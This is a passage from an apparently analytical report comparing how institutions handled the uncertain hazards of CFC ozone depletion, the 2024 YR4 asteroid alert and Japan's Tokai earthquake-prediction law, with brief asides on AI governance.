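The evidence came almost entirely from laboratory experiments and computer models. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, broadly endorsed this evidence. It estimated that if releases continued at the 1973 rate, the world would eventually lose between 2 and 20 per cent of its ozone, with a best estimate of about 7 per cent. Past releases should already have removed 0.5 per cent, but natural fluctuations of up to 5 per cent either way would have hidden a loss that small.

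A measured loss of ozone would have been a poor trigger for regulation. The Academy expected ozone to decline at first by only 0.1 per cent a year, for a total loss of 3.5 per cent after 50 years, still less than a large natural fluctuation. Averaging many years of readings would have revealed the trend sooner, but the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years, so the damage would have continued for decades after a ban.

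### The case for waiting two years

The Academy thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but advised that the government could safely wait up to two years for better measurements. It calculated that halving emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1 per cent. The delay would cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later.

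Within about a month, the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed banning CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon confirmed that it would phase out non-essential uses under its control. Officials already considered restrictions necessary unless new evidence removed the cause for concern, which put the burden of proof on the chemicals' defenders.

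The first step, restricting CFCs in aerosol sprays, was cheap, which helped. Personal care sprays accounted for over half of worldwide CFC releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1 per cent. Hydrocarbon propellants cost less than CFCs, though they are highly flammable. Consumers had also begun to act on their own. Resources reports that world releases fell by about 15 per cent from 1974 to 1975, all of it in the United States after bad publicity. The United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar restrictions, while Japan and most of Europe held back.

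The Academy's argument for delay was sound on its own figures, but it depended on a promise that research would soon reduce the uncertainty. Instead, the estimates kept changing for the next eight years.

### Estimates that rose and fell

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a new Academy panel had more than doubled the estimate of eventual ozone loss, from 7.5 per cent to 16.5 per cent, and expected half of that loss within 30 years. The Academy then lowered its estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in March 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in February 1984, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Much of the change in these estimates came from chemists remeasuring the rates of individual reactions, since a small correction to one rate could shift the result of the whole model.

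Each side used the estimates that suited it. In 1980, when the estimate was at its highest, the EPA announced plans to limit all CFC production, and producers and users formed an alliance to oppose it. They had some support from a British government report, which considered such estimates of doubtful significance. As the estimates fell, the EPA let its plan lapse. Sceptics still cited the swings long afterwards. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) said that predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase.

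Supporters of controls could reply that losing even a small percentage of ozone would cause many illnesses. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited the Academy's 1982 estimate that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer. On that basis, a 2 per cent loss would cause at least 24,000. The low estimates of ozone loss also depended on future emissions. CFC use had grown by about 10 per cent a year until 1974, a rate at which it doubles in just over seven years. By the mid-1980s production was rising again as refrigeration, foam and solvents replaced the lost aerosol market. *Ozone fears revisited* (Schiff, 1984) discussed a new calculation by Prather, McElroy and Wofsy in which continued growth could eventually raise chlorine to a level where ozone loss accelerated sharply.

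Every later estimate of the loss from CFCs fell within the range of 2 to 20 per cent that the Academy gave in 1976, which makes the swings look less damning. Anyone who had planned for that range would have had little reason to change course, while a plan based on the best estimate would have needed three revisions. But all these figures were global averages, and the first dramatic loss was over Antarctica.

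### What negotiators knew when they signed

International work began with research. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) held an expert meeting in Washington in 1977, and by its November 1979 meeting in Paris, UNEP's ozone committee was comparing national studies. Treaty talks followed in 1982. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to ban aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, so each side was proposing roughly what it had already done. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

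| Date | Event | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US aerosol ban | A plausible mechanism, but no measured loss |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention signed | The Academy's latest estimate is its lowest, and the Antarctic finding is still unpublished |
| May 1985 | British team publishes the Antarctic ozone hole | A large loss, with no agreed cause |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol signed | Satellites have confirmed the hole, and evidence against CFCs is growing but incomplete |
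| March 1988 | International panel of scientists reports on ozone trends | CFCs are the main cause of the hole, and ozone has also declined over northern mid-latitudes |

Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had found that about 40 per cent of the ozone over their station disappeared each spring. Models had not predicted this, and the team at first suspected that its instrument was faulty. Japanese scientists at Syowa, another Antarctic station, had recorded unusually low ozone in October 1982, but according to a chronology from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), researchers did not at first recognise what the reading meant. NASA's satellite images confirmed the hole in August 1985.

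The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal two years later. According to Bruce Johansen's *The Dirty Dozen* (2003), excerpted in Perlego's *Ozone Depletion*, some scientists suspected changes in the sun's output, others shifts in atmospheric circulation, and a growing minority CFCs. The decisive evidence came on 16 September 1987, the day of the signing. A NASA research aircraft flying south from Chile recorded ClO, the compound that chlorine forms when it destroys ozone, rising steeply where ozone fell. The models had not predicted the hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. These clouds form only in extreme cold, and the reactions convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone.

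News of the hole came suddenly and alarmed the public, so it had some features of a focusing event, although there were no identifiable victims. It is hard to say how much it influenced the negotiators. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintained that they had worked from projections of global depletion and had left Antarctica out of the talks because nobody could yet explain the hole. That may be true of the formal sessions, but ministers also saw the news coverage. The aerosol bans and the Vienna Convention are therefore better evidence that governments can act on an unobserved hazard than the first binding international cuts, which came only after the news of the hole.

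### A treaty built for revision

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention. It committed its members to research, observation and exchanging information, and set out how they could later add protocols with binding limits. Governments that disagreed about CFCs could therefore all sign it, and the negotiators had a reason to keep meeting.

The Montreal Protocol's first controls were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their production and consumption of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80 per cent of those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. Even with full compliance, chlorine in the stratosphere would have continued to rise. However, the final cut would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so a government that doubted the science needed a large majority to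 block it.

The protocol also required the parties to review their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. These reviews are periodic, like the Dutch ones held every six years. Separate panels cover atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology and economics. Many of the technology panel's members come from industry and can tell governments which uses already have a substitute. The panels' reports lead directly to negotiations over binding limits, a link that the newer international scientific panels on AI lack.

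The latest round shows how much work goes into one scientific report. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* from NOAA, the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, lists co-chairs from Britain, the United States and Rwanda and describes contributions from hundreds of experts. NOAA's timetable set 1 June 2026 as the deadline for journals to accept any paper the report cites. The panel met in Geneva in July to review the executive summary.

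If a review shows that the controls are too weak, the parties can "adjust" them by changing the size or date of cuts for a substance the protocol already covers. The parties try to reach consensus but can decide by a qualified majority. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. To add a new substance, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

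CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow foam and propel sprays, shows how quickly adjustments can work. These were the successive limits for industrial countries:

| Agreement | Cuts from the 1986 level | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 per cent from mid-1993, 50 per cent from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent from 1994 | 1996 |

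In five years the parties went from agreeing to halve CFC-11 production by 1998 to agreeing to end it by 1996, except for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010.

In 2018 scientists announced that monitoring had revealed a breach. Emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

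### Why the protocol worked

Scientific consensus deserves only part of the credit it often gets for the 1987 Montreal Protocol. At the time, scientists agreed that CFCs could destroy ozone, but not on how much they would destroy or whether they had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Brasseur notes that official reports on CFCs after 1976 sometimes differed sharply. Consensus better explains the steep cuts agreed in 1990 and 1992, after scientists had identified the cause of the hole.

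The availability of substitutes has a similar weakness as an explanation. Aerosol makers had alternatives in the 1970s, so the first bans were easy. But in 1987, nobody was selling a suitable replacement for refrigerators and air conditioners on a large scale. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and revived it in 1986. The prospect of limits created much of the supply of substitutes, and the technology panel could then report that faster cuts were feasible.

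A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter. This concentration helped because governments had few firms to monitor, and those firms could expect to sell the replacements. But the industry had been just as concentrated in 1980, when it successfully resisted further controls, so concentration cannot explain the change.

Industry's change of position fits the timing better. In September 1986, a year before the evidence from Antarctica was complete, the American alliance of producers and users said it would support international limits on the growth of CFCs. American firms had already lost their aerosol market while European competitors kept theirs, and environmentalists were suing the EPA to make it regulate further. A worldwide rule was better for American firms than another rule that applied only at home. In March 1988, days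 after the panel on ozone trends reported, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. The threat of national law thus seems to have led industry to support international limits, and it accepted a complete phase-out because of the science.

The treaty spread through trade restrictions and funding. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. From 1990 the parties also agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. Every country has now ratified the protocol. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

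No single case can show how much each factor contributed, but the sequence suggests that governments could begin without certainty if the first step was affordable and the rules for later steps were already in place.

### The state of recovery

Later measurements showed that the early models had been wrong mainly about how fast ozone would be lost and where. The Academy had expected a loss of a few per cent to take decades. GDRC's *The MEA Repository* reports ozone losses since 1979 of about 5.4 per cent over northern mid-latitudes in winter and spring and more than 60 per cent over Antarctica each spring, with no clear trend in the tropics.

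The parties have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

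The size of the ozone hole in a single year is still weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres at its peak. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger.

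Some of the remaining danger comes from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. The protocol does not limit this use because its drafters expected very little to escape. Emissions have been larger than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock leaks and space debris could delay global ozone recovery by up to a decade. Finding feedstock leaks requires measuring the air near the source, but large regions, especially in the Global South, have few monitoring stations. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties acknowledged these gaps but failed to agree on how new stations would operate.

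## Asteroid impact: numerical alarm levels and the 2024 YR4 test

Asteroid specialists have agreed on numerical thresholds for action, whereas the governments that restricted CFCs never agreed on how much ozone loss should force them to act. An asteroid's path depends mainly on gravity, which astronomers understand very well, so teams working from the same observations arrive at similar odds of impact. The uncertainty may be large at first, but it is not deep, because nobody disputes the model. The thresholds had their first real test in early 2025, with an asteroid called 2024 YR4.

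### From search programmes to the United Nations

Organised searches for dangerous asteroids developed in the 1990s. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across within ten years. Around the same time the astronomer Richard Binzel devised the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 based on its chance of impact and estimated size.

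Smaller asteroids are far more numerous and harder to find. On 15 February 2013, one about 20 m across exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk in Russia, with the force of about half a megaton of TNT. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned, reports that the explosion damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. The same month, a UN working group recommended an international response to the asteroid hazard, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. UN experts had been preparing the proposals for years, but the explosion probably made them easier to approve.

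The recommendations produced two bodies with separate jobs. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA chairs, links observatories, space agencies and independent astronomers. It gathers observations and decides when to issue a warning, but it cannot tell any government how to respond. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes IAWN's warnings on to all member states.

The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which brings together 20 space agencies. According to SMPAG's *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, the group's purpose is to share information, develop mission options and plan how to counter a threat. It can recommend a mission to deflect an asteroid but cannot order, fund or launch one.

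### Three alarm levels

IAWN and SMPAG have agreed on triggers for three kinds of response:

| Response | Trigger |
|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | A chance of impact above 1 per cent, for an object larger than about 10 m |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | A chance above 1 per cent, for an object larger than 50 m that could hit within 50 years |
| Authorities begin planning on the ground | A chance above 10 per cent |

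A trigger of 1 per cent will produce many false alarms. If astronomers calculate the odds correctly, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach that level will miss. The trigger is low because issuing a warning takes few resources, while a deflection mission takes years to prepare.

Warnings at the 1 per cent level should still be rare for asteroids the size of 2024 YR4. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, estimated that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about every 5,000 years. If one warning in a hundred is followed by an impact, such warnings should occur about once every 50 years. The threshold for planning on the ground is 10 per cent, which makes sense if preparing a region for an impact costs more and causes more alarm than sending a notice.

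### From discovery to all-clear

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach, as it moved out of the daytime sky. NASA, ESA and the Italian group NEODyS each calculate impact odds independently. They soon found about a 0.05 per cent chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | What happened |
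|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1 per cent | All three centres report that the odds have passed the trigger |
| 29 January | 1.3 per cent | IAWN issues its first warning outside an exercise |
| 5 February | 1.6 per cent | SMPAG decides it is premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1 per cent | The odds peak |
| 24 February | 0.004 per cent | IAWN issues the all-clear |

Even a numerical trigger required some judgement. A few days before the odds of impact passed 1 per cent, ESA's centre put them at 0.99 per cent, NEODyS at 0.89 and NASA's centre at 0.5. The teams compared how much weight they gave to each observation. According to Farnocchia, who works at NASA's centre, they agreed that minor differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1 per cent at the same time. This prevented one agency from raising an alarm while another stayed silent, but it also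 meant that the date of the alarm was partly negotiated. The centres kept their own methods, and at the peak NASA estimated the odds at 3.1 per cent, ESA at 2.8 and NEODyS at 2.3.

The first warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), said the odds of impact might reach "a couple tens of percent" by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, but would more likely drop back below 1 per cent. On 4 February the network's steering committee also settled when it would next notify the UN, so nobody would have to decide under pressure whether a new figure deserved an announcement. According to the minutes (IAWN 2025), it would notify the UN if the odds rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or were still above 1 per cent when the asteroid disappeared from view.

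The asteroid was growing fainter all this time. A full moon stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February, after which useful measurements increasingly required large telescopes (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). IAWN helped observers share the scarce time on them. The resulting observations lowered the odds of impact within days, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave them as 1 in 26,000.

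### Why the odds rose before they vanished

Small errors in measuring an asteroid's present position grow into large errors in predicting where it will be years later. For 2024 YR4 the possible positions in December 2032 formed a long, thin band, which can be treated as a line. If the positions are spread evenly along this line, and the Earth lies on it, then:

chance of impact ≈ Earth's diameter (12,742 km) ÷ length of the line

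If the asteroid's possible positions form a line 980,000 km long, the chance of impact is 1.3 per cent. New observations shorten the line by ruling out some positions, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it. At 411,000 km the chance is 3.1 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance is zero.

The real calculation includes two corrections, neither of which changes the pattern. First, the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the line than at its ends, and the probability decreases gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge, which is why the all-clear gave 0.004 per cent and not zero. Second, the Earth's gravity would pull in an asteroid that would otherwise narrowly miss. 2024 YR4 would approach at 13 km a second and strike at 17, which makes the Earth a target about 30 per cent wider than its actual diameter.

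Even if specialists thought the odds would probably rise, 1.3 per cent was the right figure to announce. Suppose new observations halve the 980,000 km line. The Earth has roughly an even chance of lying on the half that remains. If it does, the odds double to 2.6 per cent, and if it does not, they fall to zero. The average of the two outcomes is still 1.3 per cent. A rise from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent is therefore an ordinary step on the way to an all-clear, though the early stages of a real impact would look the same.

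### The Moon and the missing rule

After the Earth was safe, the asteroid could still have hit the Moon. *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032* (Feller, 2026) recounts that the chance of a lunar impact rose from 1.7 per cent to 3.8 and then 4.3. Odds like these would have required a warning for the Earth, but there was no rule for the Moon, and Borzych notes that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had any direction to monitor lunar impacts. The people who set the triggers had considered harm on the ground, but an impact on the Moon could also endanger satellites around the Earth and astronauts on or near the Moon. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) suggested adding lunar risk to routine monitoring.

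Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 for another look. Instead, the James Webb Space Telescope detected the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, published the positions before and after, measured along one axis of a plane through the Earth:

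| | Position in December 2032 |
|---|---|
| Prediction before February 2026 | −269,000 km, give or take 23,000 km |
| Prediction afterwards | −280,610 km, give or take 720 km |
| Positions that would hit the Moon | −260,500 to −257,870 km |

The margins are standard errors. A bell curve drawn from the first row puts about 4.2 per cent of the possible positions inside the lunar range, close to the official 4.3. The new observations moved the central estimate by half of the old standard error, so the earlier prediction had been sound. They also cut the standard error by a factor of 32, which left the edge of the lunar range 28 standard errors from the central estimate. NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that a lunar impact was no longer possible, and explained that the orbit had not changed but was now better known.

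### SMPAG's decision to wait

SMPAG had a harder decision than IAWN in January 2025 because its trigger included a size threshold of 50 m, and astronomers could say only that the asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 m across. Ground-based telescopes measure brightness, and a small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. The difference matters because asteroids around 50 m across "really become a threat to the people on the ground", as ESA's Richard Moissl told IFLScience in *An inside look at how humanity is dealing with the threat*.

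The group met on 31 January and concluded that it was too early to take immediate action. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that the group kept monitoring the odds and the size. It planned to reconsider at the end of April or in early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, or earlier if the threat grew. The trigger led the agencies to meet but not to plan a mission. Borzych points out that the thresholds are guidance that nobody had to follow. Webb measured the asteroid at 60 m, give or take 7 m, which was probably over the size threshold, but only in late March, after the danger to the Earth had passed.

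Waiting was reasonable because it would have used up at most about three months out of nearly eight years, and the best observations were still to come. The situation would have been much worse if the asteroid had faded from view with the odds of impact at 10 per cent. Astronomers would not have seen it again from the ground until 2028, which is too late to prepare a deflection, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in old images.

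Brent Barbee's team at NASA found that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 and reached the asteroid in February 2027, but Barbee said that nobody could yet prepare such a mission that quickly. Governments might therefore have had to commit money to a mission while the chance of impact was still only 10%.

Preparing spacecraft in advance would shorten the lead time, much as buying land early does for a dike. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) notes that a 2022 survey of priorities for American planetary science recommended practising this with a rapid flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 m across. Also in 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. Kofler, in *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*, cites this as proof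 that deflection is technically achievable. But DART's engineers had years to prepare and could choose their target.

### How astronomers could have settled it sooner

Radar might have prevented the alarm. It measures an asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope does, but only while the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, when nobody was yet sure that the asteroid mattered. The three people who operate the radar were away for the holidays, and there was no system to alert them.

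The larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have continued observing until about 2 January, but it collapsed in 2020. According to Borzych, Arecibo could have provided, within a week of discovery, the precision that took other telescopes months to reach. Without it, astronomers lacked one of their best means of avoiding a false alarm.

NASA and IAWN have since experimented with earlier alerts. When the asteroid 2025 FA22 reached level 1 on the Torino scale in April 2025, the network's administrators received an automated message, and observers had a shared channel for discussing it. But asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year, and nearly all soon drop back to 0. If each one interrupts an observatory's work, astronomers may start to ignore the messages.

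The problem will probably grow. The new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027, should together find near-Earth objects at about ten times the present rate. Experts told Borzych to expect between several level 1 alerts a year and one a month. They were unsure of the number because the same instruments may also rule out impacts faster.

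Having several centres also made the work less vulnerable to disruption at any one of them. In January 2025 wildfires closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and its servers shut down for the first time in decades. Farnocchia kept working from Idaho, and the two centres in Italy continued their own calculations. The observers similarly found it best to use two or three telescopes at a time, since one might have an undetected bias and using too many wasted effort.

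The alert also exposed a flaw in the agencies' rehearsals. Exercises usually began mission planning when an imaginary asteroid reached level 1, but 2024 YR4 reached level 3 without SMPAG starting any formal planning. When asked at a later IAWN meeting how the real case had differed from an exercise, SMPAG's chair replied that it "never got that far", according to IAWN's *21st Meeting of the Steering Committee*.

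### Whether a withdrawn alarm costs trust

Borzych judged the public communication a success. Most coverage was accurate, although one newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the possible impact zone to include extra countries, and smaller papers copied the altered version. The evidence is limited because NASA was reviewing its own work and Borzych examined news reports, not what the public believed.

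Even so, the damage was probably small. IAWN had said from the start that the odds would likely fall, and it sent the all-clear to the same people as the warning. Nobody had evacuated a city or closed a business. Japan once planned earthquake warnings that would have stopped trains, and a mistaken one would have tested public patience far more.

Later coverage was less reassuring. Feller reported in March 2026 that NASA had "walked back a prediction", although NASA had already given the asteroid a 96 per cent chance of missing the Moon and had now raised that to certainty. *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026), published by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com on 28 September, still presented a lunar impact as possible more than six months after NASA and ESA had ruled it out. If readers take each revision for a mistake, monthly alerts could reduce their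 confidence even though one episode did not.

### Who would authorise a deflection

No international body has the authority to order a deflection. SMPAG would recommend options, and the governments that own suitable rockets would decide whether to use them. Those governments might not be the ones in danger. The possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 lay along a strip from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. India's space agency was only an observer at SMPAG, and the group was still hoping to involve African agencies in its discussions.

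A push too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth would also move the point of impact along the strip, perhaps from one country to another. The country that launched the mission might then face claims for the resulting damage. SMPAG's legal working group has been preparing a report on legal questions including whether states have a duty to act, who is liable if a mission fails and which bodies might make the decision. In early 2025 the group was looking for money to pay its coordinator.

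Nuclear explosives might be the only option for a large asteroid or a short warning, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits its members from setting them off in space. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that the agencies' plan of action for a credible threat was still a draft in October 2025, seven years after they finished their report on criteria and thresholds. For their study of the nuclear option, they had only collected existing literature.

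## Earthquake prediction in Japan: a law built on a warning that never came

Asteroid alerts rest on measurements that several centres can check, but the emergency plan Japan built in 1978 relied on a signal that nobody had reliably recorded. The signal was a slow slip deep underground in the hours or days before a great earthquake. Officials kept the plan ready for almost forty years for the Tokai region, on the Pacific coast between Tokyo and Nagoya, but no prime minister ever issued a warning under it.

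### The 1976 argument

One plate of the Earth's crust pushes beneath another along the Nankai Trough, which runs for about 800 km off Japan's Pacific coast. The plates lock together, strain builds, and every 100 to 150 years they slip in an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more. The trough often ruptures in two parts. In 1854 the western half ruptured about 32 hours after the eastern half, and in the 1940s the gap was two years.

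In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, then a research assistant at the University of Tokyo, argued that one stretch of the fault was overdue. Old documents suggested that the 1854 rupture had extended into Suruga Bay, beside Shizuoka prefecture, but the 1944 rupture had stopped short of it. He concluded that strain had been building under the bay for more than 120 years and that a great earthquake could come at any time.

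Other seismologists doubted the timing. Jiro Tomari, a former science journalist, lists their reasons in a volume of essays on the law, the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震発生予測と大震法および地震防災研究* (2017). The great earthquake of 1707 had apparently not reached the bay, no record described an earthquake confined to it, and some researchers did not expect the earthquake before the twenty-first century. Hardly anyone disputed Ishibashi's other claim, that a denser network of instruments could detect the earthquake coming. China had reportedly predicted the Haicheng earthquake the year before, and optimism about prediction was widespread.

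Each step the government took then seemed to require another. It sent all the region's readings to the Japan Meteorological Agency, and in April 1977 it set up an expert committee to interpret them. Somebody then had to decide what to do if the committee saw danger, and Shizuoka's governor pressed for a special law. The ministries resisted, saying prediction was still at the research stage.

On 14 January 1978, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake near the island of Izu-Oshima killed 25 people. That morning the agency had warned of possible damage because of a swarm of smaller shocks, and many people concluded that Shizuoka had ignored a successful prediction. In response, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda ordered a bill. Officials who had said prediction was not ready now told parliament that a magnitude 8 Tokai earthquake could be predicted, and the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act passed in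 June.

### From strain gauge to standstill

The procedure, which Japanese Law Translation sets out in an official chart, had five steps:

1. Strain gauges in the Tokai region show the ground deforming abnormally.
2. The Meteorological Agency calls in its assessment committee of six researchers.
3. If the committee expects the earthquake within two or three days, the agency's head reports this to the prime minister.
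4. The prime minister consults the cabinet and declares a warning.
5. Governments and businesses across the region all carry out plans that they wrote in advance.

The officer on duty was responsible for the first step. One such officer, Hiroji Yamamoto, told the Associated Press that the shifts made him "very tense" (*Japan Defies Critics, Tries to Forecast 'Big One'*, 1992).

A warning would have brought much of the region to a halt. Trains outside the region could not enter, and trains already inside would stop at the nearest safe station. Police would keep cars out, people in tsunami and landslide zones would leave home, factories with 1,000 or more workers would get them to safety, and zoos would lock up dangerous animals. The state owed no compensation if no earthquake followed. In 1979 the designated area covered six prefectures and 170 municipalities, according to the Nippon Foundation.

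The warning system depended on "pre-slip", in which part of the fault is supposed to start sliding slowly before the whole of it breaks. It also depended on someone being willing to end the alert. Ritsuko Matsuura, a seismologist writing in the Seismological Society of Japan volume, argued that calling off a warning would take more courage than issuing one, because science offered no way to show that the danger had passed. She recalled that when Izu-Oshima was evacuated during a volcanic eruption in 1986, scientists could not say when it was safe to return, so the governor of Tokyo decided on instinct. For earthquakes, the best option she could think of was a warning that expires automatically after a fixed number of days.

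### What the law paid for, and what it discouraged

While Tokai stayed quiet, earthquakes devastated Kobe in 1995 and the north-east coast in 2011 (The Japan Times, 2018). Other forecasts of the period did little better. In *夢から醒める時* ("When one wakes from a dream"), Manabu Hashimoto (2017) recalls checking, as a student, 19 places that reports to the national prediction committee had flagged between 1970 and 1978. Only one had had the expected earthquake.

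The law's defenders can point to a companion act of 1980, which raised the national share of the cost of strengthening schools and welfare facilities in the designated area. Even Tomari, who wants the law repealed, accepts that it improved preparations in Shizuoka and paid for a better network of instruments. The law also made railways, hospitals and local governments write emergency plans, which are useful with or without a warning. Politicians from Tokyo and neighbouring Kanagawa lobbied to have their areas included, largely for the public works.

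However, faith in a warning also weakened the building works. Until 1995, according to Tomari, Shizuoka thought it enough to strengthen half of each school, because it expected pupils to have left before the earthquake struck and to take turns afterwards in the half still standing. The Kobe earthquake showed how dangerous this reasoning was. It came without warning, and more than 80 per cent of its victims died under collapsed houses and the like. Parliament then extended nearly the same building subsidies to the whole country without requiring a prediction. The subsidies therefore did not need the theory, although it is hard to know whether parliament would have paid for them in 1980 without it.

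### Giving up prediction

As late as 2016 the government planned to extend the law to the entire Nankai Trough, and The Japan Times (2016) objected that the law's premise had no scientific basis. A working group of the cabinet's Central Disaster Management Council (中央防災会議) reached the same view in its report *南海トラフ沿いの地震観測・評価に基づく防災対応のあり方について* (2017). It concluded that the emergency measures had to change because no established method could predict an earthquake's time, place and size as accurately as they assumed. Takane Hori, a modeller who contributed to the seismologists' volume, explains that researchers anywhere in the world had hardly ever observed pre-slip in the last two or three days before a great earthquake, and that in simulations a slip that looks like the start of a great earthquake can speed up and then die away.

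More instruments could not have solved this problem. Without a reliable record of pre-slip to test the gauges against, nobody could tell whether they would give warning before half of great earthquakes or one in a hundred. Forty years without an alarm did not help answer this, since neither a working system nor a useless one would have raised an alarm in that time. The same uncertainty applies to tests for AI capabilities that nobody has yet seen.

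The plan needed a warning signal that was exact as well as real, because officials could justify halting a whole region only if they were nearly certain an earthquake was coming. A plan with less disruptive first steps could have used a much vaguer signal. The government did add a lower level of alert in 2003, but the full response still depended on a prediction.

The government stopped issuing Tokai predictions in November 2017 but left the Act in place. Ishibashi, whose argument had inspired the Act, called for its repeal. He wrote that he had proposed an experiment in prediction and had always assumed that the earthquake might come without warning.

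### Notices that start from a visible event

The replacement system covers the whole Nankai Trough and is usually triggered by an earthquake that people can feel. The Meteorological Agency monitors the zone where the plates could rupture and a strip extending about 50 km beyond it.

| Notice | What sets it off | What officials ask of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | An earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more, or an unusual slow slip | Wait for the experts' assessment |
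| Megaquake advisory | Magnitude 7.0 or more, or a confirmed unusual slow slip | Carry on with daily life, but check supplies, furniture and escape routes |
| Megaquake warning | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | Leave for a week if a tsunami would arrive before you could escape |

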